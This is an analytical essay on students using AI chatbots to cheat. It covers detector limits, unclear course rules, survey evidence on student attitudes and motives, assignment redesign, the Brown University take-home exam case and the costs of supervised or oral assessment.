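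Under the deterrence model, a detector that catches 80% of cheaters and accuses 1% of honest students should deter cheating strongly, but the 80% applies to students who submit a chatbot's text more or less unchanged. The rate falls as students learn to edit. Those who are still easy to catch are in a hurry or unfamiliar with the tools, and may not be the worst offenders. A cheater's chance of punishment is also well below the detector's catch rate if the university needs other evidence to convict, as the OIA and the Adelphi ruling suggest it should.

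Turnitin's own data don't suggest that detection has limited AI writing. The company announced in February 2026 that about 15% of essays submitted since October 2025 were more than 80% AI-generated, compared with 3% when it launched its detector in April 2023. It changed the detector in between, so the figures may not be comparable, and some instructors now allow AI. The rise might also have been larger without detection. A university like Waterloo, which switched its detector off, could learn more by comparing changes in its students' work with changes at similar universities that kept theirs.

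The case for asking students about their work is stronger than the case for relying on detection scores. The OIA rejected a complaint from a student whose examiners had concerns about a dissertation and asked about it in an oral examination. The student said that AI had helped to write it, although the declaration form didn't mention this. The admission established that the student had used AI, which a detection score could not have done.

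But the instructor has to go into the conversation willing to believe the student. If 5% of essays are AI-written, about one in five flagged students is innocent, and an instructor who trusts the score may mistake a nervous explanation for a confession. These conversations also won't reach students who edited their chatbot's essay well enough to avoid a flag.

An instructor could reduce both problems by also asking some unflagged students, chosen at random, how they wrote their essays. Being questioned would then no longer imply an accusation, and students who had avoided a flag could still be questioned. If the instructor looked at the detector's scores only after these conversations, the university could compare them with what she had learned and make its own estimate of how often the detector is wrong about its students.

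## Rules about AI that students read differently

When an instructor asks a student how she wrote an essay, she may say that she had a chatbot tidy her paragraphs and didn't know this was against the rules. Some students who say this are making an excuse, but others didn't know. Students rarely misunderstand the ban on copying a neighbor's exam answers, but one course may include having a chatbot improve a paragraph in an assignment while another prohibits it.

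Most of the measures that universities use against cheating don't work on a student who doesn't see what she is doing as cheating. In the deterrence model, a student who thinks the instructor allows it expects no penalty and feels no guilt, so any benefit is enough to persuade her. She can sign a pledge not to cheat and mean it. Classmates who read the rule as she does won't disapprove. Only supervision still works, because a proctor takes away her phone whether or not she thinks using it is cheating. By the definition used here she has not cheated, but a chatbot still wrote part of her essay, and the university may punish her.

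Other students are unsure of the rule. *On the Role and Impact of GenAI Tools in Software Engineering Education* (2025) asked students at two institutions whether they would use AI if they didn't know whether it was acceptable and other students were using it. Of these students, 59% were against using it, and 41% were neutral or inclined to use it. In the same survey, 70% said their lecturers had told them what was acceptable. An unclear rule also gives students a reason not to ask if they suspect the answer is no.

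### Where students and staff draw the line

Stephenson and Armstrong gave UK undergraduates a list of uses of AI, and no more than 58% approved of any one use. Some students may have left a box unticked because they had no firm view, so these figures probably understate how many would tolerate each use.

Lund, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Academic Integrity*, asked 277 students at several large US universities in April 2024 to rate acts from no misconduct to major misconduct. Of these students, 84% rated having ChatGPT write an entire paper as major misconduct, and 51% gave the same rating to having it write one paragraph. Copying sentences from another student was major misconduct to 74%, and having a classmate help write the paper was to 45%. These students were probably stricter than most, because 91% were in graduate school.

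Chirikov's *How Instructors Regulate AI in College* (2026) used a language model to analyze 31,692 course syllabi published by a public university in Texas between 2021 and 2025. Times Higher Education's *Academics moving away from outright bans of AI, study finds* (2026) reports what share of the policies that mention a task ban AI for it. The table compares the three sources, in percent.

| Use of AI | UK students who accept it | US students who call it major misconduct | Texas course policies that ban it |
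|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a concept | 58 | – | – |
| Summarizing an article | 50 | – | – |
| Structuring one's thoughts | 43 | – | – |
| Editing or proofreading | – | – | 17 |
| Drafting text | 23 (if the student edits it) | 51 (one paragraph) | 79 (drafting or revising) |
| Submitting AI text | 15 (pasted in directly) | 84 (a whole paper) | – |

Most students and instructors object to AI drafting, and most of these instructors don't object to AI proofreading. The difficult cases are in between. In the Texas syllabi, few policies ban AI for editing but most ban it for revising, and a student can do both with the same tool. Accepting a suggested comma is within the rules of most of these courses, but accepting a rewritten sentence may not be. Programming has a similar problem because writing a program usually involves both coding and problem-solving. Only 20% of the policies that mention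 coding ban AI for it, but 65% of those that mention reasoning and problem-solving ban AI for them.

Students' views are also changing. In Stephenson and Armstrong's polls, the share who would accept pasting AI text straight into assessed work rose from 3% in the 2024 edition to 6% in 2025 and 15% in 2026. Some of these students may be thinking of courses that now ask for AI text, but the rise still means that instructors need to state a rule most students took for granted two years ago. First-year students may most need to hear it, since the high school students in *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried* had more permissive views on using AI for assignments than the university students did.

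Students also disagree about how serious different kinds of help are. Lund and colleagues asked respondents to rank five acts by seriousness. Among American students, 59% ranked using the paid version of Grammarly, a writing assistant, as the least serious, compared with 29% of international students. By contrast, 42% of international students ranked a classmate's help with writing as the least serious, compared with 14% of Americans. American and international students are therefore likely to interpret an instruction to use "only minor help" differently.

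### Beliefs and rules

*Student Perceptions of AI-Assisted Writing and Academic Integrity* (2025), a survey of 401 US students, concludes that ethical beliefs, not institutional policies, best predict how students judge and use AI in writing. Students who knew about their university's policy were no more or less likely than others to see AI use as ethical. Students who agreed more strongly that AI writing is cheating were less likely to see it as ethical, with an odds ratio of 0.77 for each step on the agreement scale.

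That conclusion is too strong. In Lund and colleagues' survey, 96% of students said they knew their university's integrity policy, leaving only 11 who didn't. A comparison with so small a group can hardly show an effect. The two surveys also share an ethics approval number and opened on the same day, so the 277 students in one are probably among the 401 in the other, and the surveys should count as one piece of evidence. Knowing a university's general policy is also different from knowing what an instructor allows on a particular essay.

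The claim about behavior is weaker still. The measure of "use" combines answers about having AI write a full paper, write a section and revise a paper, but the questionnaire seems to have asked how serious each of these was, not how often students did them. The remaining finding is about opinions, that students who think of AI writing as cheating judge it more harshly. This is still useful, because students' disapproval of cheating in general did not predict how ethical they thought AI use was. A speech about honesty may therefore do nothing for a student who doesn't consider AI use cheating.

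In *Did Alice Do Wrong?* (2025), Harrington, Zlotnikova and colleagues studied how students read a rule by giving them the same cases to judge. In fall 2024 they surveyed 262 students in an introductory programming course at the University of Toronto Scarborough and 48 students in data science courses at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea. Each student read eight stories about Alice, a beginner working on a programming assignment. In one, she pastes a function that doesn't work into an AI tool, reads the corrected version, understands the bug and fixes her own code. In another, she copies the corrected version into her assignment. Students rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that Alice had acted unethically and that she would have broken their institution's rules.

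The researchers describe the rules at the two universities as functionally identical, since both left decisions about AI to instructors. Yet students' average agreement that Alice had broken the rules was 2.81 in Canada and 1.80 in Korea, and their average agreement that she had acted unethically was 2.60 and 1.78. The amount of AI code in the assignment influenced students' ratings most, and the two groups differed most over the stories in which Alice copied code.

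Harrington and colleagues attribute the gap to national culture. They suggest that Korean students see knowledge as more communal, and that students who defer to authority may assume that anything a professor has not forbidden is allowed. But with one university per country, nobody can separate culture from the other differences between the groups. The Canadians were mostly in their first two years and taking programming as an elective, while most of the Koreans were in their third or fourth year. The researchers found no effect of year of study, but they acknowledge that people in different countries may use rating scales differently.

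The safest conclusion is that students in both groups seem to have relied on their own sense of right and wrong and assumed that the university's rules matched it. The stories did not mention any rule, yet students who thought Alice had acted wrongly usually also thought she had broken the rules (a correlation of 0.85). Corbin, Dawson and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Where's the line?*, which interviewed 19 students and 12 staff at a large Australian university. Students often built their own complicated ethical frameworks for using AI, and teachers described the strain of trying to explain a line they were unsure of themselves.

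### A different rule in every course

Students often have to decide for themselves what AI use is acceptable because their instructors haven't told them. *A Workshop Series for Effective Use of AI in Uncertain Times* (2026) describes a physics department whose campus had decided against issuing a policy and left the matter to individual instructors. Some of them, unsure what to allow, gave students no guidelines.

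Universities differ on whether students may use AI when the instructor hasn't addressed it. *Silent on Code?* (2026) compared guidance at 13 Canadian polytechnics and 14 research universities. Eight of the polytechnics and four of the universities, including Toronto, prohibit AI use unless the instructor permits it. McGill says there should be no default assumption. If students already knew Toronto's default in fall 2024, some of the Canadians in Harrington and colleagues' survey may have been describing that rule rather than a cultural instinct.

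When instructors do state a rule, it can differ between courses. The Daily Californian (2026) describes a geography lecturer at Berkeley who prohibits AI because of its environmental impact and a public policy professor who encourages students to use it for brainstorming or revisions. Both have good reasons, but a student taking both courses has to remember which rule applies to which essay. An instructor interviewed for *Barriers that Programming Instructors Face While Performing Emergency Pedagogical Design* (2025) said that course-by-course rules caused "lots of confusion".

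*From caution to adoption* cites a survey by Inside Higher Ed and Generation Lab in which 87% of students said they knew when to use AI, 41% because of the syllabus and 35% because the instructor had discussed it in class. But students may say they know a rule even when their instructor would disagree with their reading of it. Surveys like this one measure only students' confidence, so a set of test cases like Alice's is needed to show whether they agree.

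Even a student who understands the rule can break it by accident, because AI is now part of ordinary software. Chirikov told Kapoor that anyone who searches on Google uses AI, since an AI-generated summary usually appears first. A student who googles a date for an essay has probably broken a course ban on AI "in any form". Bans can also cover grammar checkers. Nevada State University's *Syllabus AI Statement Template* lists Grammarly and the translator DeepL as AI tools alongside ChatGPT, so an instructor there who bans AI outright also bans Grammarly. In Texas, most policies that mention proofreading would allow grammar checkers. *Barriers that Programming Instructors Face* found that course policies rarely mention AI inside common software.

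### Four kinds of rule

*From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 55 policy documents, most of them from universities and nearly half from the UK. Four ban AI by default, 24 permit it with limits, and 14 leave the decision to staff. Ansari chose the documents for variety and classified them alone with an AI tool's help, so the proportions don't represent universities in general, but they do show the range of rules that students meet.

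A student can obey a ban knowing only which tools count as AI, though that is harder to know than it used to be. An instructor can check compliance in an exam room but not on take-home work. Bans have some effect even on take-home work, since Middlebury students were far less likely to say they would use AI in a class that banned it. But students often break them. CU Boulder's *Academic Integrity in the Context of AI* cites studies in which up to 45% of students reported using AI in ways that course policies explicitly banned. Ansari repeats a further objection from Phillip Dawson and colleagues, who study assessment, that when students are likely to break a rule, a teacher who assumes they followed it will misread their marks. Chirikov told Times Higher Education that outright bans tend not to last, possibly because they are hard to enforce.

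If students may use AI freely, they have no limit to misread and teachers have no compliance to check. The mark then measures what a student can produce with the available tools rather than how well the student writes unaided. Instructors seldom allow unrestricted use. *Perceptions and Utilization of GenAI Tools among Data Science Students and Faculty* (2026), a small survey, found that 83.3% of faculty allowed AI for designated activities if students disclosed it, 16.7% banned it, and none allowed it without restriction.

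Setting AI rules task by task is now the most common compromise, and 31 of Ansari's 55 documents define named categories of use. The best-known version is the AI Assessment Scale, which Mike Perkins, Leon Furze, Jasper Roe and Jason MacVaugh introduced in 2023. *Comprehensive AI Assessment Framework* (2024) reproduces its original five levels. At level 1, "AI must not be used at any point during the assessment." Level 2 allows students to use AI for brainstorming, structure and ideas for improvement. Higher levels allow more, and at level 5 students work with AI throughout. According to *Structuring Transparency* (2026), institutions across the world have adopted the scale, which is available in more than thirty languages.

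A student can't tell from a level number alone which tasks she may use AI for. On Ontario Tech University's scale, level 3 allows AI for generating ideas, and level 2 allows AI proofreading of the student's original writing. The AI Assessment Scale allows idea generation at level 2. A student who transfers between universities that use these two scales and relies on the number will misunderstand what is allowed. A teacher can't tell from a finished essay whether its outline came from a chatbot, and Ontario Tech says students may have to supply drafts, citations or prompts as evidence. Little is known about whether students follow such scales. Ansari found that researchers have yet to test most of the assessment designs they have proposed for AI.

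A disclosure rule requires a student only to report how she used AI, not to work out whether the use was acceptable, so it should in principle work even when people disagree a lot about which uses are acceptable. She does have to know how much detail the teacher wants. According to Ansari, some universities accept a general statement, Hong Kong Metropolitan University requires a list of each tool and its purpose, and the University of Toronto asks for an appendix of prompts and outputs. Teachers also can't see what students leave out of their disclosures.

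Two figures suggest that most students ignore requirements to disclose AI use. Ansari cites one UK business school where 74% of students did not complete the mandatory AI declaration on their coursework coversheet. In a survey of 94 students at a Brazilian law faculty, 71% said they did not indicate when they had used AI. Some of the British students may not have used AI and thought the form didn't apply to them, and the Brazilian survey was small. The share of Texas syllabi in which instructors ask students to attribute AI use rose from 1% in early 2023 to 29% at the end of 2025, so more instructors now depend on students to disclose it.

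The deterrence model suggests why students skip the declaration form. A student who declares her AI use invites questions about it, while one who stays silent risks little if the teacher can't detect it. People who disclose AI use at work can also face negative consequences. Adding a pledge to the form might make students even less candid. In Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues' experiment in India, typing out an honor code made cheaters less willing to admit what they had done. Teachers will probably get accurate declarations more often if they decide in advance which uses are permitted and promise not to mark students down for declaring them. *Structuring Transparency* follows part of this advice, using task-specific forms that students fill in after the teacher has decided what is allowed.

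### Rewriting a vague sentence

A rule can look precise and still be vague. *Classroom Policies for AI Generative Tools* (Eaton, 2023) collects statements from syllabi. In one, students must mark which parts of their work came from AI, and "no more than 25% of the student work should be generated by AI".

Suppose Ana and Ben each have to write 2,000 words under this rule. Ana pastes in 500 words from a chatbot, labels them, and stops because she has reached 25%. Ben writes all 2,000 words himself and then has a chatbot rewrite every sentence. He counts 0% because the ideas and their order are his, but Ana would count 100% because the chatbot chose all the words. Neither knows how to count an outline. The instructor can't settle this either, because the rule doesn't specify what the 25% is a percentage of.

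If the purpose of the essay is for students to practice writing, the instructor could replace the sentence with this:

> Write the outline and every draft yourself. You may ask a chatbot to explain the readings and to point out weaknesses in your outline or draft. You may let any program correct spelling, punctuation and grammar. Do not submit a sentence that a program wrote or rephrased, even if you changed it afterwards. You may read the AI summaries in search results, but find and cite the original source. At the end of the essay, list the programs you used and what you used each one for. I will not take marks off for anything on this list that the rule allows.

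Ana now knows she can't paste in her 500 words, and Ben knows he can't have his sentences rewritten. Both know that a chatbot may criticize their outlines but not write them, and that they may search on Google. The rule lists specific acts, and people can agree more easily on whether an act happened than on how much of an essay is "generated".

The rule is still unclear in one situation, because a grammar checker sometimes corrects a sentence by rephrasing it. An instructor could clarify the rule with an example of a correction and an example of a rephrasing. To find other unclear points before the course starts, she could give a few students the rule and some short cases, as Harrington and colleagues did with Alice, and reword whatever the students disagree about.

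SUNY New Paltz's *AI Use Syllabus & General Policy Statements* advises instructors to attach an AI use statement to each assignment, since they may allow AI for outlining one and ban it from another. But a student with five courses could then face dozens of rules in a term, and some will go unread. Faculty at the physics workshop agreed that their department should offer a shared set of statements, ranging from no use to full use, so that instructors could choose a policy without writing their own wording.

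Teaching the rules may reduce misconduct as well as confusion. Lund and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Perkins and colleagues in which academic misconduct fell by 37% after students received instruction. That was before ChatGPT, when students had fewer rules to learn and teachers could more easily check whether students followed them.

### Whether a clear rule is only a request

Ben now knows that he may not have his essay rephrased, but his instructor still can't tell whether he did. In *Talk is cheap*, Corbin, Dawson and Liu raise this objection to traffic-light systems and similar schemes, which communicate rules without changing how the assessment works. They call such measures discursive. According to their definition, as quoted by Duke Kunshan University, the success of these measures depends entirely on students' "awareness, understanding, and voluntary compliance". Carrigan (2026)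 quotes a passage that puts the AI Assessment Scale and declarations in the same group. The alternative is a structural change to the task itself, whose success doesn't depend on students obeying an instruction.

*AI Policy Frameworks and the AI Assessment Scale*, a textbook chapter, reports that Perkins, Roe and Furze presented their scale in 2025 as a framework for redesigning assessment as well as a communication tool. A teacher first decides what role AI should play in a task, then fits the task's design, evidence and marking criteria to that decision. On this view, a teacher who chooses level 1 should also ask where students will do the work and who will supervise them.

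The reply is fair to the scale, which may prompt a teacher to redesign a task, but it doesn't answer the objection. If she moves a level 1 essay into a supervised room, the supervision keeps AI out. If she only prints "level 1" on a take-home essay, she is relying on her students' honesty, as the critics say.

Guy Curtis, whose argument Ansari summarizes, defends limits on AI in unsupervised work. He thinks teachers should not have to choose between banning AI and allowing any use, and he would enforce limits with several kinds of evidence, including imperfect detectors. Ansari disagrees and would pair such a rule with a check, such as asking the student a few questions about the essay.

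Whether a rule is worth having without reliable enforcement depends on what the mark is for. An exam that licenses a nurse can't rest on voluntary compliance, because even a few cheaters would make the license unreliable. In weekly exercises meant for practice, a rule is worth having even if only most students follow it. A clear rule also protects honest students from breaking it by accident, and it makes punishment fairer when a teacher catches a violation. But it is easy to write a rule and consider the matter closed. *To Police or to Guide* (2026) found that computing instructors who had difficulty policing AI were leaving students to regulate themselves, and warned them not to assume that students have full control over how they use it. Some had changed their assessments so that students who rely on AI would get lower grades. This pressures students to study differently, but it affects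 their use of AI only indirectly.

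## Students' motives and the design of assignments

A student can understand a rule about AI and still break it. Whether she does depends partly on what she wants from the course and how easily she can justify breaking the rule to herself. Teachers influence both through the assignments they set, and they can also make students do the work in a room without access to chatbots.

### Goals and confidence

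In 2006, Murdock and Anderman proposed that a student deciding whether to cheat considers what she wants from the task, whether she can do it, and what she could lose by cheating. The deterrence model deals mostly with the last of these. Psychologists distinguish mastery goals (wanting to learn the material) from performance goals (wanting to show ability or outdo others). A chatbot's proof helps a student who wants the top mark, but not one who wants to be able to prove the theorem herself. Mastery goals should therefore lower the benefit of cheating (B in the deterrence model), and performance goals should raise it.

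The evidence supports the first prediction better than the second. *Academic Cheating, Achievement Orientations, and Culture Values* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) pooled 80 studies of 40,867 participants from 27 countries. Students with stronger mastery goals cheated less (a correlation of −0.16), and those with stronger performance goals cheated slightly more (0.09). A 2023 meta-analysis pooled 163 correlations from 33 studies of 19,787 people. The average correlation with cheating was −0.17 for wanting to learn or improve and close to zero for performance goals.

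These correlations are small. If half the students at a college cheated and half had strong mastery goals, a correlation of −0.16 would mean that 42% of those with strong mastery goals cheated, compared with 58% of the rest. Under the same assumptions, the correlation of 0.09 for performance goals would mean that 54.5% of students with strong performance goals cheated, compared with 45.5% of the rest.

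Performance goals, meaning the desire to look capable or outdo others, may be more strongly linked to cheating than the averages suggest. In the 2023 meta-analysis, 147 of the 163 correlations relied on students' own reports of cheating, and only seven on cheating that researchers observed. Where researchers observed the cheating, performance goals had a correlation of 0.24 with it. Surveys could understate the link because students who care about looking capable have an extra reason to deny that they cheated, but seven correlations are too few to confirm this.

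Zhao and colleagues also found that the link between goals and cheating varied with a country's cultural values. They cite one study in which Chinese students with stronger performance goals cheated less, and another in which American students with stronger performance goals cheated more. A program based on American evidence may therefore work differently elsewhere.

All but one of the 33 studies in the 2023 meta-analysis questioned students only once. A student who has cheated her way through a course may stop caring about the material, so cheating may influence students' goals as well as result from them.

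Some students mainly want to finish with as little effort as possible. In the same meta-analysis, this goal correlated with cheating at 0.19, though only three studies measured it. Chatbots suit these students better than older methods did, because students who copied an essay had to find one first.

Cheating is also related to personality. *Personality, attitude, and demographic correlates of academic dishonesty* (Lee, Kuncel and Gau, 2020) analyzed 75 samples with more than 27,000 participants. Conscientious students cheated less (correlation −0.25), as did agreeable students (−0.13) and those confident in their academic ability (−0.28), while impulsive students cheated more. A teacher can't make students conscientious in one term but can build their confidence with practice and feedback.

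AI may make impulsiveness a more important factor in cheating. A student who wanted to hand in someone else's essay once had to arrange it in advance, which gave her time to reconsider. With AI, she can get an essay an hour before the deadline. In a survey of undergraduates across the United States, those with low self-control were more likely to cheat with AI, although they did not cheat more often overall.

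### Pressure

People who handle cheating cases often blame panic. In *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams* (The Brown Daily Herald, 2026), Love Wallace, the dean who reviews every allegation at Brown University, wrote that students usually cheat in a "split second decision" under immense pressure. Sylvia Kuo, who teaches economics there, said the students in these cases had usually not studied and were panicking. Irene Zheng, a student, blamed the grading curve, which lets only 30% or 40% of a class get an A.

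Instructors also suspect less sympathetic motives. *Understanding Students' Rationales for AI-Mediated Cheating* (2026) analyzed instructors' online forum posts about AI cheating. The instructors described capable students who feared that their own work wasn't good enough, students who looked for the assignments where AI use was hardest to detect, and students who seemed to believe that having a chatbot combine sources was a legitimate way to brainstorm. These are instructors' guesses, and a student who has been caught has good reason to mention her anxiety and leave out her wish to save time.

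*Students are more likely to cheat under intense pressure*, from the University of the Philippines, reports that students were more likely to cheat when they felt pressured or thought the act was justified, and less likely when they regarded it as cheating and morally wrong. Students can see pressure as the justification, so researchers have trouble separating the two.

### Excuses for using AI

Sykes and Matza (1957) introduced the idea of neutralization in *Techniques of Neutralization*, which lists five kinds of excuse that let young offenders break rules they accept. Four of them fit what students say about AI.

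The best evidence comes from *It's OK Because* (Kim, Toyama and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews with 20 undergraduates at 12 American universities, all of whom used AI for writing assignments at least sometimes. The researchers also collected the students' chat logs and, where students would share them, their essays and course rules. The table matches the students' excuses to Sykes and Matza's five techniques. The match is approximate because Kim and colleagues used their own categories.

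| Technique | What it means | A student's version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | It wasn't really my doing | The instructions were unclear, which is the instructor's fault |
| Denial of injury | Nobody got hurt | The only person I might be hurting is myself |
| Denial of the victim | There was nobody to wrong | A chatbot is not a person, so I haven't stolen anyone's ideas |
| Condemnation of the condemners | The people who judge me are no better | Instructors don't read these assignments or comment on them |
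| Appeal to higher loyalties | I owed it to someone else | Rare, probably because a student who uses a chatbot isn't doing a friend a favor |

Kim and colleagues counted 23 excuses, and the most common was that the assignment was "busywork" with no learning value. Several others hardly existed before chatbots. Students said an essay was theirs because they had come up with the ideas, written the prompts, paraphrased the output, or trained the chatbot to sound like them. A student who believes one of these reasons thinks she wrote the essay, so she doesn't see her reason as an excuse for cheating.

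Fifteen of the 20 students changed or contradicted their justifications during the interview. Two said they never copied and pasted AI text, but their chat logs showed that they had. Some thought their use was acceptable but still ran their drafts through AI detectors before submitting them. One student, whose instructor allowed AI if students attached their prompts, attached only the first few because she expected the instructor to think badly of her if she attached 25 screenshots.

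Other students knew they were breaking a rule and felt bad about it. One wanted to obey her instructor's complete ban on AI but kept using it, and said the ban was only "creating moral conflict". In the deterrence model, her guilt was a real deterrent, but the benefit of using AI outweighed it.

Interviews with twenty volunteers can't show how common any excuse is, and some students may have thought of theirs only when the interviewer asked. In surveys, students who make more excuses for cheating also tend to cheat more. Flutti, Travaini and colleagues, in *Neutralization techniques and academic dishonesty among Italian university students*, found a correlation of 0.63 among 205 students, well above the 0.43 in Lee, Kuncel and Gau's meta-analysis. Blaming someone else and criticizing the authorities correlated most strongly with cheating, and claiming that nobody got hurt correlated least.

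The 0.63 is probably too high for the link between excuses and actual cheating, because students answered Flutti and colleagues' cheating scale by saying what they would do, from "I would never do it" to "I would do it regularly". Someone who finds an act excusable will naturally say that she would do it. The data fit equally well with students cheating first and finding excuses later. If excuses mostly come later, arguing against them won't prevent a student's first offense, though it may make a second harder to justify.

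### Changing the assignment

Kim and colleagues conclude that instructors should explain the educational reasons for their AI rules. This advice is part of a broader approach to preventing cheating through teaching. In *Cheating Lessons* (2013), James Lang, an American professor of English, argued that students are more likely to cheat when a course stresses performance over learning, puts much of the grade on one piece of work, motivates them only with rewards such as grades, and leaves them expecting to fail. Tricia Bertram Gallant, the integrity director at San Diego who favors proctoring, and the psychologist David Rettinger make a related case for the age of AI in *The Opposite of Cheating* (2025).

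An instructor who now sets one 3,000-word essay worth 60% of the grade might instead divide it into a proposal, a draft and a final version, and let students rewrite a weak draft. She would explain what students should be able to do after writing the essay, and offer help a week before each deadline. Lower stakes and a second attempt should reduce panic, help should raise confidence, and a clear purpose should make "busywork" a less convincing excuse for cheating.

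Nobody appears to have tested the whole program by randomly assigning some courses to it and counting actual cheating. The evidence for its parts is mostly correlations between goals and cheating. Only 22 of the 163 correlations in the 2023 meta-analysis concerned the goals that students saw in their classroom or their teacher, and nearly all the rest concerned students' own goals. Classroom goals had about the same link with cheating as personal ones, which fits the idea that teachers can influence cheating through how they run a course. But students who cheat may also excuse themselves by saying that their teacher cares only about grades, and a survey would record this as a feature of the classroom.

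Lowering the stakes may work less well now that students have chatbots. Suppose cheating would raise a student's score on any piece of work by 30 points out of 100. Cheating on an exam that counts for half the course grade would raise her course grade by 15 points. Cheating on a weekly quiz that counts for 5% would raise it by only 1.5, so she has little reason to panic over a quiz. But cheating on ten such quizzes would also gain her 15 points, and a chatbot takes seconds for each. Students also dismiss small assignments as busywork more readily than large ones.

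Kuo's experience at Brown suggests the same problem. She grades homework on effort, so a student gains little by submitting a correct answer that isn't their own, but she still sees odd solutions that use terms she never taught. Exam scores in her course have fallen in the past year, although the content is roughly the same. Bobby Pakzad-Hurson, another Brown economist, noticed perfect homework alongside poor test results and cut the weight of homework in his grades.

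Larger studies have found this pattern too. The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent* describes one that tracked more than 26,000 students in grades 7 to 12 in central China for 30 months. Six months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher and they finished homework in 45 minutes instead of 64, but their exam scores were 20% lower. Students who took up AI may have differed from the rest in other ways, and the figures don't show how many broke a rule.

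The Decoder also describes a Berkeley study of more than 500,000 grades at a large Texas university. After ChatGPT's release, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points in courses with a lot of writing and programming. The increase was 16 points larger in courses that relied heavily on homework than in those that relied more on proctored exams. Some of those students had permission to use AI, but their grades still became a weaker measure of what each student could do alone.

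Instructors can keep most of Lang's program by moving the frequent, low-stakes work into class. A ten-minute quiz at the start of a seminar is still a small part of the grade, and students can't easily use a chatbot to answer it. In-class work takes time from teaching, and it doesn't work for essays or large programming projects.

### The take-home exam at Brown

The best-documented recent case of cheating on a take-home exam comes from Roberto Serrano's economics course at Brown, where scores fell sharply once students took an exam in person. In December 2025, a shooting at the university killed two people and wounded nine, including two of his students. Other students were too traumatized to sit in a classroom. Gioino (2026) reports in the Fortune article *'Humanity has chosen to become idiots'* that Serrano therefore gave his students a take-home midterm for the first time in his 34 years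 at Brown. The exam was closed-book.

On March 5, 2026, 86 students took Serrano's exam and 40 scored 100. The mean was 96, compared with 65 to 80 in earlier years, even though Serrano had made this exam harder than usual. One question had a short, direct proof, but dozens of students gave the same convoluted argument that ChatGPT produced when his graders entered the question. According to The Brown Daily Herald, students who often studied together handed in identical exams, with points lost on the same questions, so some had probably shared answers as well. Pascual (2026), in *Professor denounces mass AI fraud on an exam at Brown University*, a report in El País, writes that Serrano had conclusive evidence against at least 50 students, or 58% of the class.

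Serrano initially let the midterm stand, but told the class that the final would be in person and that only the final would count if its results looked very different from the midterm's. After that, 27 students left. Gioino reports that all 27 dropped the course, while The Decoder, citing Inside Higher Ed, reports that 18 dropped it and nine missed the final. Twenty-two of the 27 (81%) had scored 100 on the midterm, compared with 18 of the 59 who stayed (31%).

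The 59 students who took the final averaged 48.6, and 19 failed. The average on the final had never before been below 65, according to Duke Kunshan University's *AI × LEARNING* (2026). Serrano then voided the midterm and made the final worth 80% of the grade. The best student scored 95 on both exams, according to Svrluga's Washington Post report, *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating* (2026).

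These results are hard to explain without widespread cheating. But the fall from 96 to 48.6 does not measure the effect of removing AI alone, because the final was a different exam and students took it in a classroom only months after the shooting. Some of those who left may have been afraid of the room. Students who had let a chatbot do the midterm had probably also learned less for the final, which would lower their scores further.

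The class was also unusually large, with about three times the normal enrollment, and Serrano wonders whether students signed up because the syllabus promised take-home exams. The law professor Matthew Sag hints at the same explanation in *AI, Accommodations, and Assessment Integrity*. If the exam format attracted students who planned to cheat, the 58% figure is weak evidence about Brown students in general. The case does suggest that an easily abused format can attract the students most likely to abuse it, as McCabe suspected of colleges without honor codes.

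The students had signed an academic integrity pledge when they took the exam, but they must have thought they were very unlikely to get caught. The evidence was much stronger against the class than against most individuals, since any one student might have found the convoluted proof alone or scored 100 honestly. Administrators told Serrano to report each case individually. He called this "ridiculous", but a committee that punishes individuals needs evidence about each one. He avoided the problem by holding an in-person final, which replaced the suspect grades without requiring him to accuse anyone.

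Staff on a graduate public health course faced a similar choice. EDUCAUSE Review's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the course's three-day, open-book final, which students took at home. Thirteen answers had the same paragraph structure, vocabulary and material from outside the course, and when the teaching team tried a commercial AI tool, its output had these features too. The team withheld the grades while it decided what to do.

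Serrano criticized Brown's response, saying that senior administrators at first did not reply to him. The Academic Code Committee later sent a note calling the case "a wake-up call". In July, the university published a committee's recommendations on AI in teaching, which Duke Kunshan University quotes as advising faculty to "de-emphasize punishment". The recommendations were probably not a verdict on Serrano's class. According to Brown University's *Generative AI in Teaching and Learning (GAITL) Committee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026), the committee delivered its draft in February, before the exam, and revised it after further discussions. Milder punishment would probably weaken deterrence only slightly on take-home work, where cheaters are rarely caught.

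Brown University (2026) reports that the committee found many syllabi unclear about AI, and that an expanded committee shared sample statements with faculty in August. Clearer syllabi would help students who are unsure of the rules, but Serrano's students knew that the exam was closed-book. He responded by abolishing take-home exams and giving homework no weight in the grade.

### Secure assessments and what they cost

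A secure assessment is a test in which the examiner can know who did the work and with what help. The usual form is a supervised written exam, and close supervision eliminated copying in the German experiment. Students can also write an essay over several supervised sessions, using notes they prepared at home, or answer an examiner's questions aloud. None of these is perfectly secure. Svrluga describes calculators with cameras and built-in AI, and glasses that can show a student answers without the professor noticing.

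An oral exam is the hardest to cheat on with a chatbot, because the examiner can follow up on any answer, but it also takes the most staff time. Examining 200 students for 20 minutes each takes about 67 hours, not counting breaks or a second examiner. Supervising the same students in a two-hour written exam takes about 10 staff hours with five supervisors, or 48 at the German experiment's ratio of supervisors to students, plus time to mark the papers.

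An instructor could save time by questioning only some students about work they did at home. Suppose she picks 40 of the 200 at random, which takes about 13 hours, and the conversations expose half of the cheaters she talks to. A cheater's chance of getting caught is 20% × 50%, or 10%. This would be enough to deter the student in the earlier example, who rated the benefit of cheating at 10, the penalty at 100 and her own reluctance at 5. But a poor explanation doesn't prove cheating, since a nervous student may fail to explain an essay she wrote herself. It would be fairer to tell students in advance that the conversation counts toward the grade, and to mark what they say.

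In *Oral versus written assessments* (2012), Huxham, Campbell and Westwood randomly assigned 99 students to answer the same biology questions aloud or on paper. Those who answered aloud got better marks, although students were more nervous about oral exams. Some of the advantage may have come from examiners prompting students who got stuck.

Anxiety may also affect results less than students fear. Theobald, Breitwieser and Brod (2022), in *Test Anxiety Does Not Predict Exam Performance When Knowledge Is Controlled For*, followed 309 German medical students preparing for a major exam. Anxious students did worse, but no worse than their practice test results predicted. The study is weak evidence about students with severe trauma, like some of Serrano's. He could perhaps have offered those students a small supervised room or an individual oral exam and kept the usual exam for the others.

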